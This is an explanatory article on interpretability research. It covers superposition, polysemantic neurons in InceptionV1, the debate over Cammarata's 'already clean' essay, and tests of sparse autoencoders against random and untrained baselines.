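| Picture | p | b | ReLU(p + b − 1) | ReLU(p − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beagle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

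The first combination detects only cars and the second only poodles, so two neurons carry more than two features. The scheme fails when a poodle and a beagle appear together, because the later neuron then responds as it would to a car. If nothing in the network combines p and b in this way, the car's effect on the dog neurons does not store information about the car for later use. Olah and colleagues described how the car feature spreads across dog neurons, and argued that later layers could separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely occur together.

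### Three features in two dimensions

It is hard to test for superposition in a real image network because nobody has a complete list of its features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial data with known features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

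h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The biases in b can shift the results up or down. Training minimises the squared difference between the output and x, giving more weight to errors on some features than on others.

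Take three features, two dimensions and b = 0, and give the features directions of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying one of these directions by itself, entry by entry, and adding up gives 1. Doing the same with two different directions gives −0.5. The network therefore computes:

| Features present | x | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
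| Two | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is present, the other two outputs receive negative interference, which ReLU removes. When two are present, each comes out at half its true value. When all three are present, they cancel completely.

Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and 0 otherwise. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output p for the third. The average squared error would then be p(1 − p). With the shared arrangement, the squared error is 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages

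0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. Sharing has an error about 65 times smaller when each feature is present 1 percent of the time, but more than twice the error when each is present half the time.

Elhage and colleagues found the same tendency in trained networks. In one example, a network represented 20 features of decreasing importance using five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important ones and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions. They first formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, then more complicated arrangements as sparsity increased. A version without the final ReLU always represented only the five most important features, because it could not remove the interference.

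These experiments show that gradient descent can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks, and two differences matter for the cat-car neuron. First, the middle layer h has no nonlinearity, so its axes are arbitrary. The basic model therefore shows that features can share a space, but not that unrelated features can share a neuron. Second, each artificial feature is an independent random number, whereas a cat and a car in photographs might have something in common that a neuron could detect.

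### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose a cat adds (2, 1) to the activations of two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and a car adds (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both objects because neither feature is aligned with a single neuron. The next layer can still recover the strength of the cat feature exactly from (2h₁ − h₂)/3 and that of the car feature from (2h₂ − h₁)/3, even when both objects are present. There is no superposition in this example, since the two neurons represent only two features.

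Neurons can also come to respond to unrelated features by chance during training. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) studied networks with more than enough neurons to give each feature in the data its own. Random starting weights connect each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. Certain penalties, or noise in the activations, then favour concentrating each feature on one neuron. If two features start out strongest on the same neuron, training can strengthen both connections, so that the neuron responds to both features.

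Such coincidences are common for the same reason that people in a small group often share a birthday. Among 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs. If each feature starts out strongest on a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons have no feature. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the number of coincidences. Polysemantic neurons can therefore appear even in a network with plenty of room, so finding one is weak evidence of a shortage.

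### The October 2026 essay

In October 2026, Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the things a single neuron responds to are mostly related. He had helped write the 2020 essay and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He describes the new essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. In it, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames the network's design, which made its later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made those layers look even more mixed up than they were.

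According to a press account, DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), he re-examined the images that activate neuron 4e:55 and its connections to earlier and later neurons, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts have this shape, as do fox faces, rising flames and jets of water. Soft, round shapes tend to inhibit the neuron. Another press account, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists round faces, balls and wheels as examples.

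雷峰网 also attributes the whiskers in the older visualizations to the many pictures of cats and dogs in ImageNet. Because of them, a search for the highest activation tends to add parts of these animals, even if the neuron mainly responds to the shape. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints to keep the search closer to the way real photographs activate the network.

Cammarata reinterprets the car circuit in a similar way. He writes that he and Olah found it in 2019, that it is the only such circuit he has seen, and that "nothing reads that combination". In the poodle and beagle example, this would mean that no later neuron computes p + b − 1. According to 雷峰网, his team used ablation and traced slopes through the circuit, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera. The neurons' visualizations looked like dogs because the training images include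 far more dogs than cars.

雷峰网 adds that the car signal passes from these neurons into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. That seems to conflict with Cammarata's statement that nothing reads the combination, though both could be true if later layers take only the pose from these neurons and get evidence of a car elsewhere. The two explanations predict different effects of removing the neurons. If they store the car feature, the network should get worse at recognising cars from any angle, but if they detect pose, it should get worse mainly at recognising cars seen from the front. The pose explanation fits less well with the original circuit's car neuron, which detects wheels below windows, because wheels are easiest to see from the side.

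### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of these neurons arise through a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those, much as a branch grows smaller branches. His example is a language model neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. For images, 雷峰网 describes a neuron that might start with yellow rapeseed flowers, then extend to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers and then to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

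Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to respond to things that look unrelated, and both predict more specialised neurons in a network with more capacity. Under superposition, the combination of things a neuron responds to is nearly arbitrary, because many other combinations would work almost as well. Under recursive generalization, however, each thing is similar to something the neuron already detected, so the combination provides evidence about what the network has learned.

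Cammarata's main evidence from vision comes from networks he trained himself. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons. He improved the network's design without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable. DeepTech深科技 identifies the new design as ConvNeXt and mentions its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer doesn't have to reproduce information that later layers need.

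Cammarata also trained versions of the new network that differed in size by up to 300 times, and judged all of them broadly interpretable. A single neuron detected many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had different neurons for specific kinds.

A more extreme experiment reduced layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, which contains the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10. The network was then trained from scratch, with no residual connection to carry information around the layer. According to both press accounts, the ten neurons became broader and did not turn into random mixtures. 雷峰网 reports that one neuron detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and that two others responded to round shapes.

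### Finding a shared shape after the fact

A property shared by cat faces and car fronts is weak evidence that the neuron detects that property, because people can usually find something that two unrelated pictures have in common. Suppose people can name 1,000 visual properties, each true of one picture in ten, independently of the others. On average, two unrelated pictures would share ten of these properties, three would share one, and four would share 0.1.

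The foxes, flames and water jets make the V shape a more convincing explanation because it has to fit more kinds of picture. However, they are not three independent cases, since foxes look like cats and flames look like jets. The neuron's third trigger from 2020, cat legs, could also be described as a V when two legs are planted apart. How easily that description can be applied is a reason to want a better test.

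Researchers could test this neuron the way they tested the curve detectors, because a V is easy to draw. If Cammarata is right, a plain V with no fur or metal should strongly excite the neuron, and its response should change smoothly as the angle widens. A round-faced cat with clear whiskers should excite it much less. If the cat excites it strongly and the drawing has little effect, the description from 2020 was closer to the truth. Even a neuron that passed these tests might need a narrower label than "V shape" if it doesn't respond to most other Vs, such as those in shirt collars, forked branches and open books.

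The pictures at the neuron's negative end are useful evidence because the 2020 explanation did not cover them. But they reveal more about how the neuron computes its response than about what it passes on. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron, so the next layer receives 0 both for a round wheel that pushes the neuron's input far below zero and for an irrelevant patch of sky that leaves it at zero.

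Researchers could also compare the circuits through which cats and cars activate 4e:55, as Hamblin and colleagues did for terrier faces and metal cylinders. If the neuron detects one shape, the two circuits should be nearly the same. Different circuits would make it harder to argue that the neuron simply detects a V. They would not prove that cats and cars are unrelated, since InceptionV1 also detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways before combining them.

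Recursive generalization needs a stricter test than the V shape. A chain with enough small steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible route from rapeseed to broccoli is weak evidence if someone works it out only after training. The order of events during training is better evidence. If the neuron responded to yellow objects before round ones and to round ones before broccoli, the chain would describe what happened. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way. He also retrained the original InceptionV1. Its deep layers were still messy, and he reports that the least legible neurons he could find were expanding into closely related things. Predicting from a checkpoint what a neuron will respond to next would be more convincing.

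### Who decided what was interpretable

The figure of 99 to 100 percent depends on what counts as easily interpretable. In summarizing his results, Cammarata gives no criterion for this and names no raters. He says a similar figure for language models depends on how weak activations are treated and what one considers "one thing", and that such numbers should serve only as a rough guide. The same applies to his vision networks, where a judge who accepts "things facing the camera" as one thing will find more interpretable neurons than a judge who expects an object.

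An interpretation that comes easily can also be wrong, as people's misplaced confidence about DINOv2's features showed. To test how much Cammarata's percentage means, researchers could combine the images that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons, present them as if they came from one neuron, and ask the same judges for its function. A score of 99 percent for real neurons would be much less impressive if the judges found a clear function for 60 percent of these mixtures than if they found one for 2 percent.

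Other measurements do not show the same advantage for ConvNeXt. Zimmermann and colleagues found its neurons harder for people to predict than those of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which also scored highest in their automated comparison. Neither of their tests was restricted to last layers, so their results are compatible with ConvNeXt's advantage if GoogLeNet's neurons are clear in early layers and confusing in the last. Their ConvNeXt was also about 13 times as large as GoogLeNet. Still, a claim that newer designs have cleaner neurons needs to specify the layer and the test.

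### Whether the new network rules out superposition

The comparison between designs is the best argument in the essay. If InceptionV1's last layer was jumbled because the network had too few neurons for its features, another network of the same size, trained on the same images, should have the same problem. Better tools can't explain the whole difference, because the original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains and examines it today.

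The argument depends on how one measures size. DeepTech深科技 describes the networks as having similar numbers of weights, but superposition depends on the number of neurons in a layer. A standard ConvNeXt block expands its channels fourfold before applying the nonlinearity, so the redesigned network may have had more neurons for the same number of weights. Results from the smaller versions partly address this concern. They had much less capacity and, according to Cammarata, their neurons became broader without starting to respond to unrelated things.

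The ten-neuron experiment is a limited test of the superposition hypothesis. In the toy model, a shortage of dimensions leads to superposition only when features are sparse, but the features in mixed3b are fairly common. The curve detector that researchers studied most closely is active in about 11 percent of cases, and lines and textures occur in nearly every photograph. Sharing neurons among such common features causes a lot of interference, so a network may do better with a few broad detectors even if superposition is real. Compressing a late layer, where dog breeds and types of vehicle are much rarer, would test the hypothesis better. The test would also need to measure the drop in accuracy, because a network that no longer makes fine distinctions has fewer features to store.

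Superposition also doesn't depend solely on the two examples from 2020. If Cammarata is right about both, the hypothesis loses the cases that made it popular. He knows of no published circuit that could replace the one with the car. But the mathematics of the toy model remains valid, and DeepTech深科技 likewise cautions that his essay has not overturned the theory. Other polysemantic neurons also need explaining. MILAN described one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, which might both count as round things with dark spots. It is harder to imagine a common feature for the ResNet-50 neuron that PURE split into lipsticks and boars.

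Such neurons do not prove superposition, since accidents of training or badly aligned features could also produce them. Researchers would have to show that a layer in an image network carries more features than it has neurons and that later layers recover those features separately. The car circuit seemed to show this, and without it the case for superposition in InceptionV1 is mostly theoretical.

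Even if recursive generalization explains these neurons, it does not make them monosemantic. A neuron that responds to rapeseed, dogs and broccoli still seems to respond to several kinds of thing. Knowing that similarities connect these things makes the neuron easier to study, but someone who knows only that it responds to rapeseed will wrongly predict its response to broccoli.

### Replies to the essay

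Some critics question how much the findings matter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. According to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. This fits the problem with the 99 percent figure, because a loose enough standard would make almost any neuron count as readable.

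Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. That is a fair description of the step from the retrained networks to neural networks in general, but it is unfair to the retrained networks themselves, which are experiments that others can repeat. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the most advanced models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His point is compatible with Cammarata's results in vision, because someone might be able to describe every neuron in a layer and still not know how they work together to produce an answer.

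Cammarata accepts part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that his findings were not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remained an open question. The last concession is important because superposition is a hypothesis about combinations. Even if each neuron in a layer is easy to describe, their joint activity could carry further features.

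The dispute now extends to language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that individual neurons are suitable units for studying these models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that larger models need more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

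## Sparse autoencoders as a replacement for neurons

If a layer stores its features in combinations of neurons, researchers have to find those combinations without knowing in advance what they represent. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which produced the features that Colin and colleagues tested in six vision transformers. The method and much of the evidence about its weaknesses come from work on language models.

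### From activations to a sparse code

Training an autoencoder requires no labels and leaves the original network unchanged:

1. Run many images through the network and record one layer's activations. At each position or patch, they form a vector x of n numbers.
2. Encode x as a longer list z of m numbers, most of them zero.
3. Decode z by multiplying each of m directions by its number in z and adding the results. The sum x̂ should be close to x.
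4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights by gradient descent to bring x̂ closer to x while keeping z sparse.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use these equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Researchers call the entries of z features, but the main question about the method is whether they are properties that the network itself represents.

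Take a layer with two neurons and a list of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far x points along each direction and keeps only the largest result (k = 1):

| x | Match with each direction | z | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0, 4, 3.2 | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |
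| (4, 3) | 4, 3, 4.8 | (0, 0, 4.8) | (2.88, 3.84) | 1.96 |

The vector (3, 4) also equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second. That fits just as well, but it uses two features and its penalty is 7λ instead of 5λ, so the sparsity rule selects the single direction. This is the wrong result if the picture shows two things that each excite one neuron, rather than one thing that excites both.

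### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve neurons of InceptionV1 leave two wide gaps in the range of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as the neurons they replaced. Gorton then tested how the features responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations, as earlier researchers had done with the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

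The autoencoder was not trained on drawn curves, so the new detectors' responses to them are better evidence than a set of top-activating photographs. But these responses do not show that InceptionV1 uses the detectors. Adding the outputs of two neighbouring curve neurons and subtracting a threshold can also produce a detector for curves at an orientation between the two that those neurons prefer, whether or not any later neuron computes that sum.

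Other features split neurons that had seemed to respond to several things. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the last was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that how the autoencoder divides a neuron depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

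The main experiments on mixed3b covered only the parallel branch with 5 by 5 filters, which contains most of the layer's curve neurons. When Gorton trained on all the branches together, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in that branch. An autoencoder trained on one branch will miss part of any feature that spans several. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and the results as examples that are probably representative but were not systematically tested.

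### Blind ratings in vision transformers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared features with neurons more systematically in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labels. For each layer, they took a random sample of 640 features and neurons and showed raters the images and patches that activated each one most. Without knowing which were features, the raters judged whether each was interpretable, with "yes" scoring 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 non-specialist students. Both groups gave features significantly higher average scores than neurons in every layer.

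These scores measure clarity, not correct prediction. The autoencoders worked on the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer, and the comparison neurons appear to be the individual entries of these vectors. The axes of these vectors are arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect the entries to be interpretable. The ratings are good evidence that autoencoders find directions that are clearer than arbitrary axes, but they don't show that the features are clearer than the neurons inside the MLPs.

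Features were easier to interpret in early and late layers than in the middle, where some represented things like the narrow space between two objects. Some early features depend on how a transformer divides the image into patches. For example, one detects L-shaped corners only when they lie within a single patch. The second layer of the label-trained network also has curve features that together cover all angles. A larger curve detector in a later layer gets its input from line and smaller curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1.

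Kim and colleagues also used features as the parts of circuits. They measured how much of the network's score for a class a circuit preserved, averaged over circuits of many sizes:

| Network | Circuits of neurons | Circuits of features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

If the neurons are arbitrary axes, the comparison has the same weakness as the ratings. A feature circuit can also include an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so a faithful circuit may still rely on something nobody has interpreted. The researchers accepted autoencoders that left up to 15 percent of the variation in a layer unexplained.

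The circuits were still useful in practice. The one for "freight car" contained a graffiti feature, because many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti. Kim and colleagues removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes. The network then better separated real examples of a class from pictures with only the misleading cue (the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while accuracy fell by just 0.1 percentage points.

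### Changing one feature at a time

Stevens and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature. They encode a patch's activations x, change one number in z from zᵢ to zᵢ′, and decode the result. They also add back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that the autoencoder's mistakes don't affect the outcome. The network then continues from

x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

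where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Setting a feature to zero therefore subtracts its contribution and leaves everything else in x as it was.

In a bird classifier, changing features for particular markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. In a network that labels each part of a scene, Stevens and colleagues could suppress the "sand" or "grass" label while preserving the others.

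Stevens and colleagues also checked feature labels against new images. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

Any direction can replace dᵢ in the equation for x′, including one that no autoencoder has found. A change in the output shows that the network is sensitive to dᵢ, but researchers need to compare dᵢ with other directions to learn whether it is special.

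### Random baselines

One such comparison, in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), favoured autoencoders. It used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to find the smallest category containing all the ImageNet classes on which a feature is active. The feature's score is the share of that category's classes on which it is active. A feature active on every kind of whale in ImageNet and on nothing else scores 1. Of 491,520 autoencoder features from 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 scored above 0.99. Only 6 of 491,520 random vectors scored that high, and none of the 61,440 entries in the network's own vectors did.

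The gap between 479 and 6 is hard to attribute to chance, although 479 is only 0.1 percent of the features. The count of zero for the network's own entries is weaker evidence, because their axes are again arbitrary and because they are rarely exactly zero, which leaves them little chance of being active for only one category.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It began with artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each autoencoder was given the correct list length and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while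 the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions.

They then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a language model, and trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values:

| Version | Variation explained | Accuracy of identifying a concept from one feature | Score for editing one fact without changing others |
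|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On an automated interpretability test, the autoencoder with close to random directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual scores are not enough to establish that a decomposition is meaningful.

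That conclusion is right about the scores, but "match" is too strong, because no single baseline in the table comes close to full training on every measure. In significance tests across three model layers, full training was better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

The most successful baseline is also only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A direction within this limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a chosen feature at right angles to the starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was also trained. The version with a random encoder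 is a stricter test of what activates a feature, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders from four layers of CLIP with completely random ones. They chose rarely active features and looked at images from several levels of activation. The trained features were not always clearly better. Some in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers judged the features by eye and published no ratings, so this comparison is a reason to include random features in a blind study but only weak evidence of the size of the difference.

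A different control randomises the network and trains the autoencoder normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. When they replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell close to chance.

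A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network largely preserves that sparsity. The autoencoder would then describe the data rather than anything the network has learned. In an image network, a feature for green patches could also come from the data alone. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores did not measure. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. Interpretable features can therefore reflect learning, but a high average score is not enough to show that they do.

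### Tests against annotated concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested vision autoencoders against concepts that people had already labelled. They allowed several features to represent one concept together. Their method picks the feature that best matches the concept's images, removes the images it accounts for, and looks for another feature that matches the rest. It stops when a new feature no longer improves F1, which combines precision and recall.

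Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and one feature is active on 60 of them and on no other images. Its F1 is 2 × 60/(60 + 100), or 0.75. Another feature is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 10 images without a striped belly. At least one of the two features is active on 100 images, 90 of which show a striped belly, so using them together raises F1 to 0.9.

Such a match could still come from a background that often appears with striped bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a striped belly. If the match is right, changing the belly from solid to striped should switch on the features for "striped" and switch off those for "solid".

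Of the tests the researchers tried, only these two reliably separated trained autoencoders for CLIP and DINOv2 from untrained ones. This is the best evidence so far that training a vision autoencoder brings its features closer to human concepts. However, the untrained autoencoders had entirely random weights, which makes them a weaker baseline than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained ones. The tests also cover only labelled concepts, so a feature that matches an unlabelled concept does not improve the score.

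Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, question the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that a network's activations are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions from a long list, each of which matches a concept that people understand. Training can produce a long list of nearly perpendicular directions, of which each activation uses only a few, without any direction meaning anything to a person. Some concepts may also need several dimensions, in which case no single direction can represent them.

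Chiaburu and colleagues measured interpretability more directly by testing how well a description of a feature predicts its activations. A model captioned each patch of an image. A language model read the captions and activations from five images that strongly activate a feature and proposed a description. It then used the description to predict the feature's activation on each patch of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They checked the procedure in a user study and applied it to DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels. Established measures of interpretability correlated neither with this score nor with one another.

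One of those measures, the monosemanticity score, had agreed quite well with human judgments. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when participants chose which of two sets of images was more uniform, they agreed with the score in 79 percent of cases. The results are compatible, because a feature's top images can look alike even if a description of them predicts its other activations badly. Errors by the captioning model may also weaken the correlation.

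### Features that split, merge or change between runs

The length of the list affects which features an autoencoder finds. Klotz and colleagues describe three common problems:

- **Splitting.** One concept breaks up into several features, such as "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and one for bellies.
- **Absorption.** A general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. A "dog" feature might be inactive on beagles because a "beagle" feature already includes what beagles share with other dogs.
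- **Composition.** Concepts that often occur together merge into one feature.

Longer lists matched the annotations better in their tests, but tended to respond less accurately when a single attribute changed. They recommend moderate sizes.

Even with the same settings, two autoencoders may find different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared language-model autoencoders trained on different amounts of data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Those trained on 5 million activations had reconstruction close to that of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. But in one type of autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features found with 5 million activations had a close counterpart in the reference, compared with 29 percent for 50 million.

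Ghosh and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights found substantially different features. The features still covered similar spaces, and the unstable ones contributed little to reconstruction. If activations lie in a plane with no preferred axes, one autoencoder may describe it with two perpendicular directions and another with the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Both describe the plane correctly, but neither pair is uniquely the one that the network uses. This is a serious problem for following one feature through training, because a change could come from the autoencoder instead of the network.

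### Whether autoencoders create mixtures

If individual neurons are already clean, as Cammarata argues, an autoencoder could create the kind of mixtures it is meant to separate. In the small example above, suppose wheels contribute (3, 0) to the two neurons and windows contribute (0, 4). Each feature has its own neuron, so the layer needs no further decomposition. But if most pictures with wheels also show windows, the autoencoder reduces its loss by learning the direction (0.6, 0.8), a "car" feature that mixes the two. An interpreter would then report one feature even though the network has two clean neurons.

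Autoencoders can also split a neuron that has one coherent role. Gorton's autoencoders split a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. The two features give a more precise description, but they don't show that the original neuron was a mixture of unrelated things.

Blind raters found the autoencoder features clearer than the units in every layer, which is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that autoencoders mainly scramble clear units. But those units were probably the arbitrary axes of the activations between a transformer's layers. Cammarata's claim about vision concerns neurons with a nonlinearity, so the ratings leave it largely untested.

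*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* used an automated measure of interpretability to compare a network's original neurons with directions found by an autoencoder and by K-means, a much simpler method that sorts activations into groups and takes the centre of each. The autoencoder directions scored higher than the neurons, and the K-means directions scored higher still. This suggests that some combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than the neurons themselves, but it gives no reason to think that the autoencoder's combinations are the ones the network uses.

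A fairer blind study would compare MLP neurons after their nonlinearity, autoencoder features from the same layer, and features from an autoencoder with a random encoder. Raters would predict how each responds to new images, including images that excite it only weakly. If they predicted the neurons as well as the trained features, the autoencoder would have added little. If they also predicted the random features as well, the task would be measuring something other than what the network learned in training.

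## Untrained, partly trained and separately trained networks

Researchers cannot tell from a finished network alone which of its detectors training produced. Random starting weights can make some neurons respond more strongly to one kind of picture, and a neuron that looks meaningful may be an accident of one training run. Researchers can check for both by comparing the network with untrained networks, separately trained networks, and checkpoints, which are copies of its own weights saved during training.

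### Searching a random network

If none of a network's 10,000 neurons detects faces, a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate will still label about 100 of them as face detectors. Repeating the test on new pictures removes nearly all of these, because only about one in 100 would pass by chance again. Testing for more concepts makes the problem worse. With 1,000 concepts and the same false-positive rate for each, the average neuron would pass ten tests by chance.

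In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found more face-selective units than chance would produce. They gave AlexNet's convolutional layers random weights and showed the network grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The pictures were similar in brightness, contrast, size and position. Across 100 such networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces (P < 0.001). If no unit had a preference, a single test at that level would pick out at most about 43.

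The units also responded more to faces than to other images in four sets of new pictures, which false positives would not do. They responded much less to scrambled faces, so they were not simply detecting eyes or skin texture. A simple classifier that used 465 of these units distinguished faces from other pictures about as well as one that used the whole layer.

The preference is therefore real but can be weak. With 200 pictures on each side, a unit can pass the test even if a random face excites it more than a random other picture only about 60 percent of the time. Baek and colleagues also count each position in each channel as a separate unit, so their 43,264 units belong to only 256 neurons in the sense used for InceptionV1. The face-selective units did not come mainly from particular channels, and units at different positions in one channel had different preferences. Single units tolerated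 a fair amount of movement, resizing and rotation of the face, but the results do not show that any untrained channel detects faces across the whole picture, as a curve neuron does for curves.

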